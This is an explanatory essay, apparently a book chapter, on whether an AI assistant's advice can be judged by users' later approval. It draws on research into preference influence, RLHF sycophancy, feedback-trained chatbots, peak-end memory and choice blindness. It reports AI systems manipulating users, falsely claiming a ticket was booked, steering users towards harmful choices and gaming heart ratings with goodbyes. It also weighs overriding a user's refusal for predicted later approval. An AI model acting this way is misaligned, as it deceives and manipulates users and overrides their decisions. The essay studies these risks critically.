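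The assistant has a perfect record by the criterion of later approval. It need not have intended to lower the user's standards, and whether training could reward an assistant for doing so is a separate question. Anthropic's test of whether the user would, on reflection, endorse their reliance on the assistant may not reveal a problem either, because the user would reflect with the wants they have now.

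The researcher could show the user all three conversations together. The user might be dismayed by a pattern they had never noticed, or might say they always knew the assistant was cautious and liked it for that. The researcher could also find out whether the course is still open and offer to pay for it. But the user might decline either because they are happy as they are or because they have lost their nerve.

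The researcher has to consider what the user's life is like. If they have lost touch with their friends, let their health go and could no longer manage in another job, the advice has probably harmed them, even if they warmly approve of it. If they spend their free hours gardening and having long lunches with their parents, a smaller life may suit them very well, and an observer who pities them is making the kind of mistake Barnes describes.

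An assistant can do this without a researcher. It could remember that the user once wanted to live abroad, and mention it when the third chance comes up. It could ask what they have been doing lately as well as whether they are happy. It should ask the same questions of a user who left for the job abroad, since people can also get used to working until nine every night and eating alone.

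## When the assistant shapes the person who will judge it

Training on later approval could produce an assistant like the one that talked its user out of the course, the promotion and the trip, even though that assistant had no plan to lower the user's standards. Suppose a developer tries a bold version and a cautious version, and surveys their users after three years. Users of the bold version attempted more, and some of their attempts failed, so 80% approve of the advice. Users of the cautious version have come to want little beyond what they have, and 90% approve. If the developer trains on these ratings, the next version will be more cautious, and its users may want even less.

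Later approval can be decent evidence that advice helped if nobody chose the advice to win approval. When people thank a friend years later, the most likely explanation is that the friend helped. Training weakens this inference because it reinforces whatever raises approval, and a system can raise approval either by helping people or by changing what they approve of. A training goal creates an influence incentive when it rewards a system for changing the person who evaluates it. This problem didn't arise with the television shoppers because their information changed but their wants stayed the same.

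### A model with a changing judge

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest formal treatment of this problem. It starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model of a system that makes one decision after another. At each step the world is in some state, and the system takes an action that affects the next state. A fixed reward function gives each step a score. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score.

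Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which is everything that affects how the person evaluates the system, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world. For the user with the job offer, the state of the world might be the city they live in, an action might be a recommendation, and θ might include how much they care about independence. The same Sunday lunch with their parents could score 9 under one θ and 4 under another.

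A policy can therefore be best under one of a person's reward functions and terrible under another. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Learning more about the person doesn't remove the ambiguity, because they already assume that the system knows all these reward functions and how they change.

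In this framework, influence is a difference from what would have happened if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it makes the person's reward functions develop differently than they would have under inaction. The definition covers both good and bad influence, such as a teacher's effect on a pupil and a swindler's effect on a victim, and it includes side effects. It also requires specifying what inaction would be, which is hard for an assistant that someone has consulted every evening for three years.

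### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone, which returns him to his natural state. The rewards for each step are:

| | System leaves Bob alone | System shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him the theories, even if he already believed them, while Influenced Bob wants it always to show them, even if he stopped believing them. Because they disagree about the best policy, the case is normatively ambiguous. The choice is also self-ratifying, because each policy produces a Bob who approves of it.

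To train the system, a developer has to decide whose reward function scores which step. Over H steps, three simple possibilities are:

Real-time reward = the sum, from t = 0 to t = H − 1, of R(s_t, a_t, s_(t+1); θ_t)

Initial reward = the sum, from t = 0 to t = H − 1, of R(s_t, a_t, s_(t+1); θ_0)

Final reward = the sum, from t = 0 to t = H − 1, of R(s_t, a_t, s_(t+1); θ_H)

Here s_t is the state of the world at step t and a_t is the system's action. The formulas differ only in the last subscript. Real-time reward scores each step by the values Bob has at that step, and initial reward scores every step by the values he started with. Final reward scores every step by the values he ends up with, including steps that happened while he valued something else.

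Final reward is the criterion of later approval in mathematical form. θ_H represents the later self, the number of steps determines when that self judges, and the sum covers everything that happened up to then. The familiar argument for it is that people refine their wants over time, so a course of events is best evaluated in retrospect. The formula requires the later self to give a number, whereas the criterion required only approval or disapproval.

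Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system either always leaves him alone or always shows him the theories. The totals are:

| Steps | Real-time reward, left alone | Real-time reward, influenced | Final reward, left alone | Final reward, influenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 30 | 300 |

Under real-time reward, natural Bob scores the first conspiracy theory −100, and he scores each later one 100 because he has come to like them. Over H steps, influence therefore scores −100 + 100(H − 1), compared with 10H for leaving him alone, and it scores higher from the third step on. Under final reward, influenced Bob scores every step in retrospect, so natural Bob's objection is never counted. Influence scores higher even if there is only one step, because influenced Bob scores that step 100. If natural Bob's score were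 −1,000 instead of −100, influence would still score higher from the first step under final reward, but would take 13 steps to do so under real-time reward.

The result depends on how enthusiastic influenced Bob is. If he scored his treatment at 5, final reward would favor leaving him alone. A developer who recorded only approval or disapproval would see both Bobs approve and have no reason to prefer either policy. But across many users, the approval rates will rarely be equal. If 90% of natural Bobs approve and 95% of influenced ones do, training on yes-or-no verdicts will also produce conspiracy theorists.

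According to Carroll and colleagues, the numbers show that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist only if we can compare points from different selves and add them up over time, which philosophers dispute. The conclusion also assumes that neither Bob exaggerates. Natural Bob could object more strongly until influencing him no longer raised the total, influenced Bob could respond by claiming to enjoy the theories more, and neither would ever have a reason to stop.

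Another reply is that influenced Bob is misinformed, since most conspiracy theories are false. That may be true, but a second story has the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can leave her there or nudge her to work out, which would give her energy. Tired Diana doesn't want nudges, but energized Diana wants them even for times when she is tired. Many people who would protect Bob from the system would let the trainer nudge Diana. If they are right, any formula that uses only these numbers will get one of the two cases wrong, because it has to treat them alike.

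### Making someone easier to please

Carroll and colleagues also describe Alice, who has health problems. She asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Even if the assistant did nothing to change her mind, it isn't obvious which request it should follow.

Now suppose the developer trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction. During training, the assistant learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. It therefore ignores her first request, calms her down and supports her fast food habit. In the end Alice is truly satisfied and endorses what the assistant did, although the Alice who first asked for help might have been horrified.

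She may know what fast food does to her and approve anyway because she no longer minds the risks. Soothing someone is not always wrong, since a person who worries about every meal might be much better off worrying less. The two cases get the same final reward if both people end up equally content.

A system can also make someone easier to please without talking to them. In another example, a person and a robot cook soup together in a video game. The person initially prefers some tasks to others but comes to enjoy whichever task they do. Each soup requires three trips with onions but only one with a plate, so someone who loves carrying onions enjoys making each soup more. If the person initially prefers carrying plates, a robot that maximizes final reward has an incentive to block the plates until the person gives up and carries onions. The person will come to like carrying onions and rate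 the game highly. The user who stayed at home could have learned to love quiet evenings in much the same way if the assistant kept finding sound reasons against going out.

### Letting the first self decide

Scoring everything by the person's original values seems to solve this. Natural Bob would never see a conspiracy theory, and Alice would get her vegetables. Such a system would also seem to have no incentive to change people, since changing them could not raise its score.

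But the original values may be bad. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when training starts, a system maximizes initial reward by showing him the theories forever. If he stopped believing them, the system would do best to make him a conspiracy theorist again, whatever he now wanted. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a user called Charlie and then trains on long simulated conversations with him. If Charlie currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Updating the chatbot's model of his preferences may not help, because by then he may ask for more of the same.

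Initial reward can also favor changing the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his assistant could motivate him to. Judged by his initial preferences, the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there, although the poet he becomes would hate the life and rate each step −10. The example still works if that rating is made arbitrarily lower.

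Final reward serves Derek no better. The policy that scores highest pushes him into poetry and then stops at the last step. His old ambition returns in time for the final evaluation, and he approves of years that he disliked while living them. An assistant that knows when the user will be surveyed can raise its score by influencing the user's frame of mind on that date.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Each either encourages undesirable influence in some of their examples or makes an assistant so cautious that it would often do nothing.

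### How far ahead the system looks

After the trouble with GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A simple example from Carroll and colleagues shows why that can help. A recommender can offer news or clickbait. Clickbait gets more reward at first, but it disillusions the user with the recommendations, so everything the system offers afterward gets less. A recommender that optimizes only for the next step chooses clickbait, while one that optimizes over a longer period mostly chooses news. Final reward also favors news, since clickbait would produce a later self who dislikes it. Later approval is therefore a good criterion when bad influence eventually annoys the person.

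It works badly when the influence lasts and the person is happy with it. Looking further ahead gives a system time for influence that takes many steps, such as gradually changing someone's idea of a good evening, and more time to benefit from the change. Carroll and colleagues prove a result of this kind for real-time reward, in cases where a person has two possible reward functions and can't change back. Suppose the system can give the changed person a higher average score per step than it could ever give the unchanged one. Then, if it looks far enough ahead, every best policy changes the person, because the gain at each later step eventually outweighs any one-time loss from making the change.

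A developer can build a far-sighted system without meaning to. Some recommenders choose one item at a time, picking the one they predict will most improve a long-term measure, such as whether users come back. Repeatedly retraining these predictions on the results resembles a standard method for learning long-range plans. Noisy predictions and changing users may weaken the effect in practice, but a chatbot that writes one reply at a time could also become more far-sighted if its developer repeatedly retrained it on users' satisfaction months later.

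### How close RLHF comes to final reward

Carroll and colleagues suggest that RLHF, the standard method of training on human ratings, already resembles final reward. A rater reads a whole response before comparing it with another, so if reading it changes the rater's mind, they judge it by their changed views. We can treat each token (a word or part of a word) as one step and the rater's opinion after the last token as θ_H. A model can then get higher ratings by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward information, which fits the sycophancy observed in practice.

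Carroll and colleagues admit that this somewhat stretches the idea of a change in preferences. A rater who starts to like a response halfway through reading it hasn't changed what they want from life. The comparison also requires raters to start each response in the same frame of mind, unaffected by the last one. And if a step is a whole turn of conversation, the usual training optimizes only one step ahead, which makes RLHF a short-sighted objective. Carroll and colleagues list it under both headings.

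RLHF also differs in that the rater is usually a paid stranger who won't live with the consequences. The incentive is then to influence the rater, about whom the model normally has no information. RLHF would be closer to final reward if users rated each conversation at the end, and closer to real-time reward if they rated every reply as it arrived and the developer trained on the total.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) also describes RLHF as a method that privileges later or retrospective evaluations. In ordinary RLHF, though, the evaluation comes only a minute or two after the response. RLHF's known faults are good evidence that a response can win over the person who judges it, but they provide little evidence about how people would judge it after five years.

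### Models trained on users' reactions

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of training on users' own ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In the setting closest to retrospective endorsement, a user who was unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying smoking, asked the chatbot for advice, then made a decision and continued the conversation. Users who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the harms, and far more of its users went ahead. It could get better ratings by steering users towards that choice, without having to change what they valued.

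Williams and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic, since the simulation ensured that users enjoyed the harmful choice. Many real users would regret it. But another experiment suggests that a few suggestible users could be enough for a chatbot to learn harmful behavior. In simulated therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging behavior such as drug use or violence. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful behavior, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. A developer who looked only at average approval would see a high score, because the chatbot pleased both groups.

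Precautions helped less than the experimenters expected. Drawing up to three quarters of the training data from safety datasets barely reduced the harmful behavior, although the model's scores on standard safety tests improved. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked in some settings. In another, where the chatbot had learned to claim falsely that it had booked a ticket when the booking system had failed, filtering led it to learn to talk users out of the trip instead.

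When Williams and colleagues had the therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. That reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply. Either way, an assistant's assurance that it is acting for the user's long-term good is poor evidence that it is. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and didn't significantly increase harm compared with one or two steps, so the experiments didn't confirm that looking further ahead makes things worse.

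Meta has tried training chatbots on the reactions of real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the hearts that people leave on Meta AI's replies to build a model that predicts whether a reply will get one. They then trained two chatbots partly on its predictions, giving hearts three times as much weight in one as in the other. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the lightly trained version received 9.7% more hearts than a chatbot without this training, and the heavily trained one received 28% more. Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase was from about 0.1% of replies to 0.128%. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, respectively.

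The replies became more cheerful, but the heavily trained chatbot also said goodbye too often. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.72%. In the training data, messages containing it were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people tend to leave hearts at the end of a conversation. The chatbot therefore learned to bring about the moment when people tend to judge it well, much as Derek's assistant would. The goodbyes were easy to spot, but an assistant that gradually lowered a user's expectations would be harder to catch, since no single reply would look odd.

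Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they go with longer use. New users who hearted a share of replies ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. They hope to train on retention and trust in future, which would make the user's later self the judge. They didn't measure whether the chatbots changed their users.

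### Whether conversations change what users value

Several experiments have looked for such changes using chatbots that had not been trained on later verdicts. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) begins with a choice much like the job abroad, between better pay in another city and a partner who wants to stay. In the study, 200 US adults gave advice on three real dilemmas and filled in a questionnaire about their own values each time. For the second dilemma, some participants talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The chatbots were told to support the participant's thinking without recommending anything or promoting any values. A control group read a fixed list of considerations drawn from the same models.

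After the conversations, participants gave more priority to self-interested values, especially success and status, relative to values concerned with other people. The shift was small to moderate, at 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations compared with the control group. It had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a chatbot. That is reassuring about lasting change, but a user who accepted the job within the hour would have acted on priorities they didn't hold the next day, and five years abroad could make those priorities permanent. Participants' opinions of the chatbot didn't predict how far they shifted, so their ratings of it wouldn't have revealed the effect.

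The effects of deliberate persuasion seem to last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which people chatted for five minutes with a chatbot instructed to shift their moral judgments. The effects lasted two weeks. Neutral chats had no such effects, yet participants found the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing.

An assistant could also gain approval by changing whom people want to turn to. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked participants whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one. After five minutes with an AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. About two thirds of these participants had preferred the AI from the start, so the gap is less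 alarming than it looks because most of it comes from people who talked to a stranger and became more willing to talk to another one. Some may also have learned that the AI was more supportive than they had expected, which is a change in information rather than values.

Shi and colleagues then ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. Participants' preferences about whom to talk to shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. This is closer to the worry about the user who stayed at home and talks to the assistant most evenings. Their approval of the assistant could rise because they have come to care less for talking to people.

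A sycophantic assistant might shape its user's judgment by making other people seem worse. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the effect named in its title, from a study with 12 sessions over three weeks. If friends come to seem like hard work, an assistant can look better by comparison without improving. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that, over repeated sessions, people in every group rated a chatbot as more competent and useful, felt closer to it and told it more about themselves, whether or not it was personalized. A developer who compared first ratings with later ones could therefore mistake growing familiarity for better advice.

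*Long-term Measurements* (2026) lists weaknesses of trials like these, including short durations and participants who drop out. Dropouts are a particular problem when later approval is the criterion. If the people an assistant annoys stop using it, average approval among those who remain will rise even if nobody has changed their mind.

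## What people say when they are asked afterwards

Suppose nobody trained the assistant on later verdicts, and the user who went abroad has much the same values as before. After five years, a researcher asks the user whether the assistant's advice was good, and they answer honestly. They still have to remember the five years, sum them up, and work out why they went. Psychologists have studied all of these tasks, mostly with experiences and choices much smaller than a move abroad.

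### How an experience ended

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 students put a hand in cold water twice. The short trial was 60 seconds at a moderately painful 14°C. The long trial, with the other hand, was the same 60 seconds plus another 30 while the water slowly warmed to 15°C, which most students found less painful but still unpleasant. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Although the long trial added more pain, 22 of the 32 chose it, as did 24 of 37 in a replication.

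On average, the students judged the durations of the two trials correctly, but they also said that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, and they chose accordingly. One muttered that the choice didn't seem to make much sense. Of the 21 students whose discomfort had clearly fallen during the last half minute, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11.

Kahneman and his collaborators explain such results by what psychologists now call the peak-end rule. People judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its last one, and give little weight to how long it lasted. In an earlier study, patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, reported their discomfort every minute during procedures that took between 4 and 69 minutes. Their discomfort at the worst moment and at the end predicted how they rated the procedure afterwards, but its length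 did not.

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested whether changing how a colonoscopy ends affects how patients remember it. For a randomly chosen half of 682 patients, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, so that the procedure ended more gently. These patients rated their total discomfort at 4.4 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.9 for the others. Over the next five years or so, 53% of them came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others. That difference could easily be chance, though it became statistically significant after adjustment for medical history, the reason for the procedure and its findings.

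A doctor could win more approval afterwards by adding mild discomfort to the end of a procedure. Kahneman and colleagues think few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to improve a memory, yet patients who had been through both versions would generally choose the longer one. They doubt there is a simple answer to which preference should count. One possible reason to favor the later preference in medicine is that a milder memory may make someone more willing to return for a test that can detect cancer. An assistant could improve its ratings in the same way without any such benefit. If it was especially helpful in the week before a survey, users might think better of several years of mediocre advice, even though their values hadn't changed.

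The peak-end rule has held up fairly well. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak and end of an experience and people's later evaluation of it. The correlation with duration was close to zero. But the average of all the moments predicted later evaluations about as well as the peak and end did. In the colonoscopy trial, average pain was a better predictor (a correlation of 0.56) than the worst pain (0.44) or the final pain (0.33). Later evaluations therefore seem to reflect the intensity of an experience reasonably well but its duration poorly, so a user might describe two lonely years abroad in much the same way as one.

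The peak-end rule doesn't hold everywhere. It implies that people are less satisfied with a very good gift followed by a lesser one than with the very good gift alone. *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (2019) reports three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97, none of which found this effect.

Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, come closer to the user's situation. They asked 1,889 people how they felt several times a day for four weeks, then asked them to judge their well-being in retrospect. The best, worst and latest experiences influenced these judgments more than they should have. The size of the effect depended on how the question was worded, and whole weeks had more influence than single moments. If this extends to longer periods, the user's verdict on five years abroad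 may depend heavily on one terrible winter and the past few months.

All of these studies concern how an experience felt. A user who remembers that the assistant misread the employment contract can fault it for that no matter how the years abroad ended. The peak-end rule is a bigger problem when the researcher asks "How has it been?" and treats the answer as a judgment of the advice.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

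In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces. Participants pointed to the face they found more attractive, and the experimenter sometimes handed them the photograph and asked them to explain their choice. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected. Participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected, and some mentioned features that only that face had, such as earrings.

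Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness. They later repeated the experiment with jam and tea in a supermarket. Shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, picked one, and then sampled what they thought was the same one while explaining their choice. They noticed at most about a third of the swaps, though some of the pairs were very different.

People care much less about strangers' faces and free samples than about where they live, and someone who stayed at home won't believe that they moved abroad. But a user could easily forget why they made a decision. Suppose they told the assistant that they wanted a job because it would give them more independence, and five years later the assistant's summary of the conversation wrongly gives the salary as their main reason. When a researcher asks about it, the user may sincerely explain why the money mattered so much, and then praise the assistant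 for finding them a well-paid job.

Harman recommended asking people why they judge their lives as they do, so that we can discount judgments based on an attachment that the choice created. Choice blindness weakens this remedy. When asked for their reasons, some of Johansson's participants mentioned earrings that the face they had chosen didn't have, so those reasons can't have explained their choice. A user's account of why they are glad may be no more reliable. A researcher can reduce the problem by showing the user the original conversation, which records what they said they wanted at the time.

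### Liking an option more after choosing it

Psychologists have long reported that choosing something makes people like it more. In the standard experiment, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. They usually rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. The usual explanation is that people want to feel they chose well. If that is right, users will think better of any decision once they have made it, so an assistant gains some approval whatever they decide.

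In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Keith Chen and Jane Risen objected that this result would appear even if choosing didn't change people's preferences. Ratings are imprecise, and a choice gives further information about what the person already liked. Suppose the user's true liking is 7 for going abroad and 5 for staying, but they rate both at 6. They will probably choose to go. When they rate the options again, the most likely scores are 7 and 5, which differ by two points even though the user's preferences haven't changed.

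To show that this happens, Chen and Risen had some participants rate the items twice before making any choice. Between the two ratings, the items these participants later chose rose relative to the ones they later rejected, before any choice could have caused the change.

Imprecise ratings don't fully explain why people rate an option higher after choosing it. If they did, the later rating would simply be a better measure of what the user had wanted from the start, which would be good news for anyone who relies on later approval. *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (Enisman et al., 2021) combined studies designed to avoid this artifact and still found a small to moderate effect. In a 2014 choice blindness experiment by Johansson's group, people who had accepted a swapped photograph as their own choice were later more likely to prefer that face. Imprecise ratings can't explain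 this result, because these people had actually preferred the other face.

Some of the user's later approval therefore probably comes from having made the choice. The effect is too small to make a miserable life abroad look like a success, but it could decide a close case, such as when the user would rate life abroad 8 and life at home 7. Users who stayed at home will also have come to like their choice more, which is another reason to compare both groups' verdicts.

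### Regret in real conversations

None of these experiments involved an assistant. The largest body of evidence about what users say after acting on an assistant's help comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic. They analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, using automated tools so that nobody had to read them.

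Sharma and colleagues looked for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning a risk that the conversation distorts a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions. A distorted belief is one that doesn't match reality. Value judgments and actions are distorted if they don't fit the person's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each kind of risk as none, mild, moderate or severe:

| Kind of risk | Example of a moderate case | Example of a severe case |
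|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant supports a questionable belief | It confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgments | The user regularly asks it what is right or wrong | The user trusts only its moral guidance |
| Actions | The user regularly hands over significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

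Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, users were more likely than average to give a thumbs-up when the risk was moderate or severe.

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had actually occurred. Users' reactions depended on the kind of harm. A summary of about 50 conversations describes people who sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached to partners, relatives and people they were dating. Many regretted it at once and felt that the words weren't their own. Another summary, also of about 50 conversations, describes people who came to believe elaborate falsehoods, such as that intelligence agencies were watching them. Some ended relationships or lost money as a result, but most still held the belief and expressed no regret. Users gave a thumbs-up much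 less often than average when there were signs of distorted actions, but more often than average when they had adopted false beliefs.

People regret only the harms they notice. If someone sends a message that doesn't sound like them, they may get an angry reply within the hour. But someone who wrongly believes that their colleagues are spying on them may treat a closed office door as further proof, and be grateful to the assistant for helping them see it. They may still feel that way five years later. In the study of television shoppers, later ratings exposed the misleading chatbot because the experimenters told buyers whether the television had the feature, but often nobody can correct a private belief about colleagues.

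A developer who trained an assistant to avoid regret might therefore make it more careful about drafting messages but not about encouraging delusions. Yet the study found signs that a user had adopted a false belief in more conversations (0.048%) than signs of distorted actions (0.018%).

The contrast is partly a result of how Sharma and colleagues identified the harms. They usually couldn't observe a user's values, so they relied on expressions of regret or resentment to tell when an action had gone against those values. It is therefore unsurprising that the people they identified were sorry and gave low ratings. Someone who was pleased with a scripted message they had sent would probably not be counted, even if the message misrepresented them. The finding about false beliefs doesn't have this weakness, because acting on such a belief counted whether or not the user regretted it. But it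 depends on a language model's judgment, from one side of the story, that the belief was false.

The study has other limits. It covers one company's assistant, and it treats each conversation separately, so it misses anyone who regretted something later and never came back to say so. The classifier was usually within one level of human raters on a four-level scale. Users choose whether to leave a rating, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer to the assistant, and some of these users might endorse having done so. The study is good evidence that people can approve of an exchange that is harming them, but because users usually give a thumbs-up early, it can't show how many would still approve years later.

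Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would reflect users' liking for such exchanges. They used a preference model, which scores answers during training, to choose among Claude's answers to 360 artificial prompts designed to bring out disempowering replies. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not change the share of disempowering ones much. The preference model had been trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, so it didn't simply reproduce users' tastes, but it didn't counteract them either.

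### Changing one's answer for no clear reason

People can give different answers to the same question even when nothing relevant has happened in between. If the user's verdict in the fifth year differs from the one in the fourth, that doesn't necessarily mean the user has learned something or changed their values.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, such as number of dependent children, years of life they would gain and time on the waiting list. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. Six cases appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that people wouldn't recognize the repeats.

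Depending on the case, people departed from their own usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time. They never learned what happened to a patient, so the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found can't explain these changes. If someone gives their usual answer 80% of the time and each answer is independent of the last, two answers will differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. A developer who surveyed such people twice would see almost a third of them reverse their verdict, even if none had changed their mind in any lasting way.

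People were less consistent on difficult cases, where several features favored each patient. They also tended to be less consistent if they took more features into account. A choice between a career abroad and a life near family also has several features favoring each option, so a user's verdict on it may be less stable than their verdict on a television. Ordinary users could also be less consistent than the participants, because Keswani and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check.

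Some of the inconsistency was systematic, as some people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that they may have been getting tired, in which case an AI system should follow their earlier answers, or working out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow the later ones. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right, so Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons as well, though choice blindness is a reason to be cautious about those too.

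When AI models predicted people's choices, their error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group than for the most consistent one, depending on the type of model. Predictions for the least consistent group also tended to get worse as time passed after training. But the study lasted only two weeks and concerned strangers' kidneys, so it doesn't show how much people's judgments of their own lives vary. A developer could estimate this by asking some users the same question twice within a few days. Changes over the years would suggest that users had really changed their minds only if they were larger than this short-term variation.

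### Who asks, and how often

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) reviews research that found people answer a question differently when a computer asks it directly than when they read it on a form. They are polite to computers, though they often deny it. If the assistant collects the verdict itself, which would be convenient because the user is already talking to it, a user who would tick "no" on a form might say that the advice was fine.

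Nepal and colleagues examined a randomized trial in which young adults spent four days reflecting on their careers. Some talked to an agent based on GPT-4o, while others answered nearly the same questions in a written survey. In the larger of the trial's two studies, those who talked to the agent ended up slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful about them. To find out why, Nepal and colleagues classified all 17,930 turns of conversation from both studies.

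One difference was that the survey asked for each decision once, while the agent kept asking. In the larger study, about 15% of the answers to the agent's requests for a decision didn't contain one, because the participant wanted to combine two options or didn't know. The agent almost always asked again, and just over half of these exchanges then ended in a commitment. The wording of these commitments scored 3.82 for certainty on a five-point scale, compared with about 4.3 for other commitments.

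Participants who received more of these requests also reported more doubt at the end, after adjusting for their doubt at the start. The association is moderate (a standardized coefficient of 0.25, from 107 people), and it was the only one of 32 that held up. The requests were not assigned at random, so undecided people would receive more of them and might have ended up more doubtful anyway. Nepal and colleagues therefore describe the pressure to decide as the best-supported explanation, not a proven cause. They found no link between the number of requests and doubt a month later.

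Flattery was another possible explanation, because laboratory studies had found that it can do harm. The agent was instructed not to be overly agreeable, but it praised or reassured participants in about half of its turns, almost regardless of what they had said. Participants who received more praise did no worse on any measure. However, 45% of the agent's requests for a decision came with praise in the same turn, so it often endorsed an option while asking the person to choose. The agent was also supposed to ask gently challenging questions, but did so in only 1.2% of its turns.

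These participants were making plans, so the trial is only indirect evidence about later verdicts. But an assistant with the same habits would be a poor interviewer. Suppose it tells the user that moving abroad was a brave decision and then asks whether they are glad they went. The user says, "In some ways." The assistant asks whether that means yes on the whole, and the user agrees. The developer then records an approval, although the user's first answer was more accurate. The developer would probably get a better idea of what the user thinks from a written question that comes from someone else, allows "partly" and "I don't know" as answers, and is asked only once.

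## Later approval against present refusal and other people's claims

Suppose an assistant could predict very accurately what its user will think in five years. The user tells it to turn down a job abroad, but the assistant predicts that if it accepts the offer in the user's name, the user will feel bound to go and will later be glad. That gladness might be good evidence that the move had helped, but it would not settle whether expected approval can outweigh the user's present refusal.

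### Consent that comes afterwards

Philosophers discuss this question as part of the ethics of paternalism, which Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), defines roughly as interfering with someone's liberty for that person's own good. Dworkin describes parental paternalism as a wager that the child will one day see that the restrictions were wise. He calls this later approval future-oriented consent, and it depends on what the child "will come to welcome", whatever the child thinks now. He presents it as a limit on parents' power because it rules out restrictions that the child will never come to accept.

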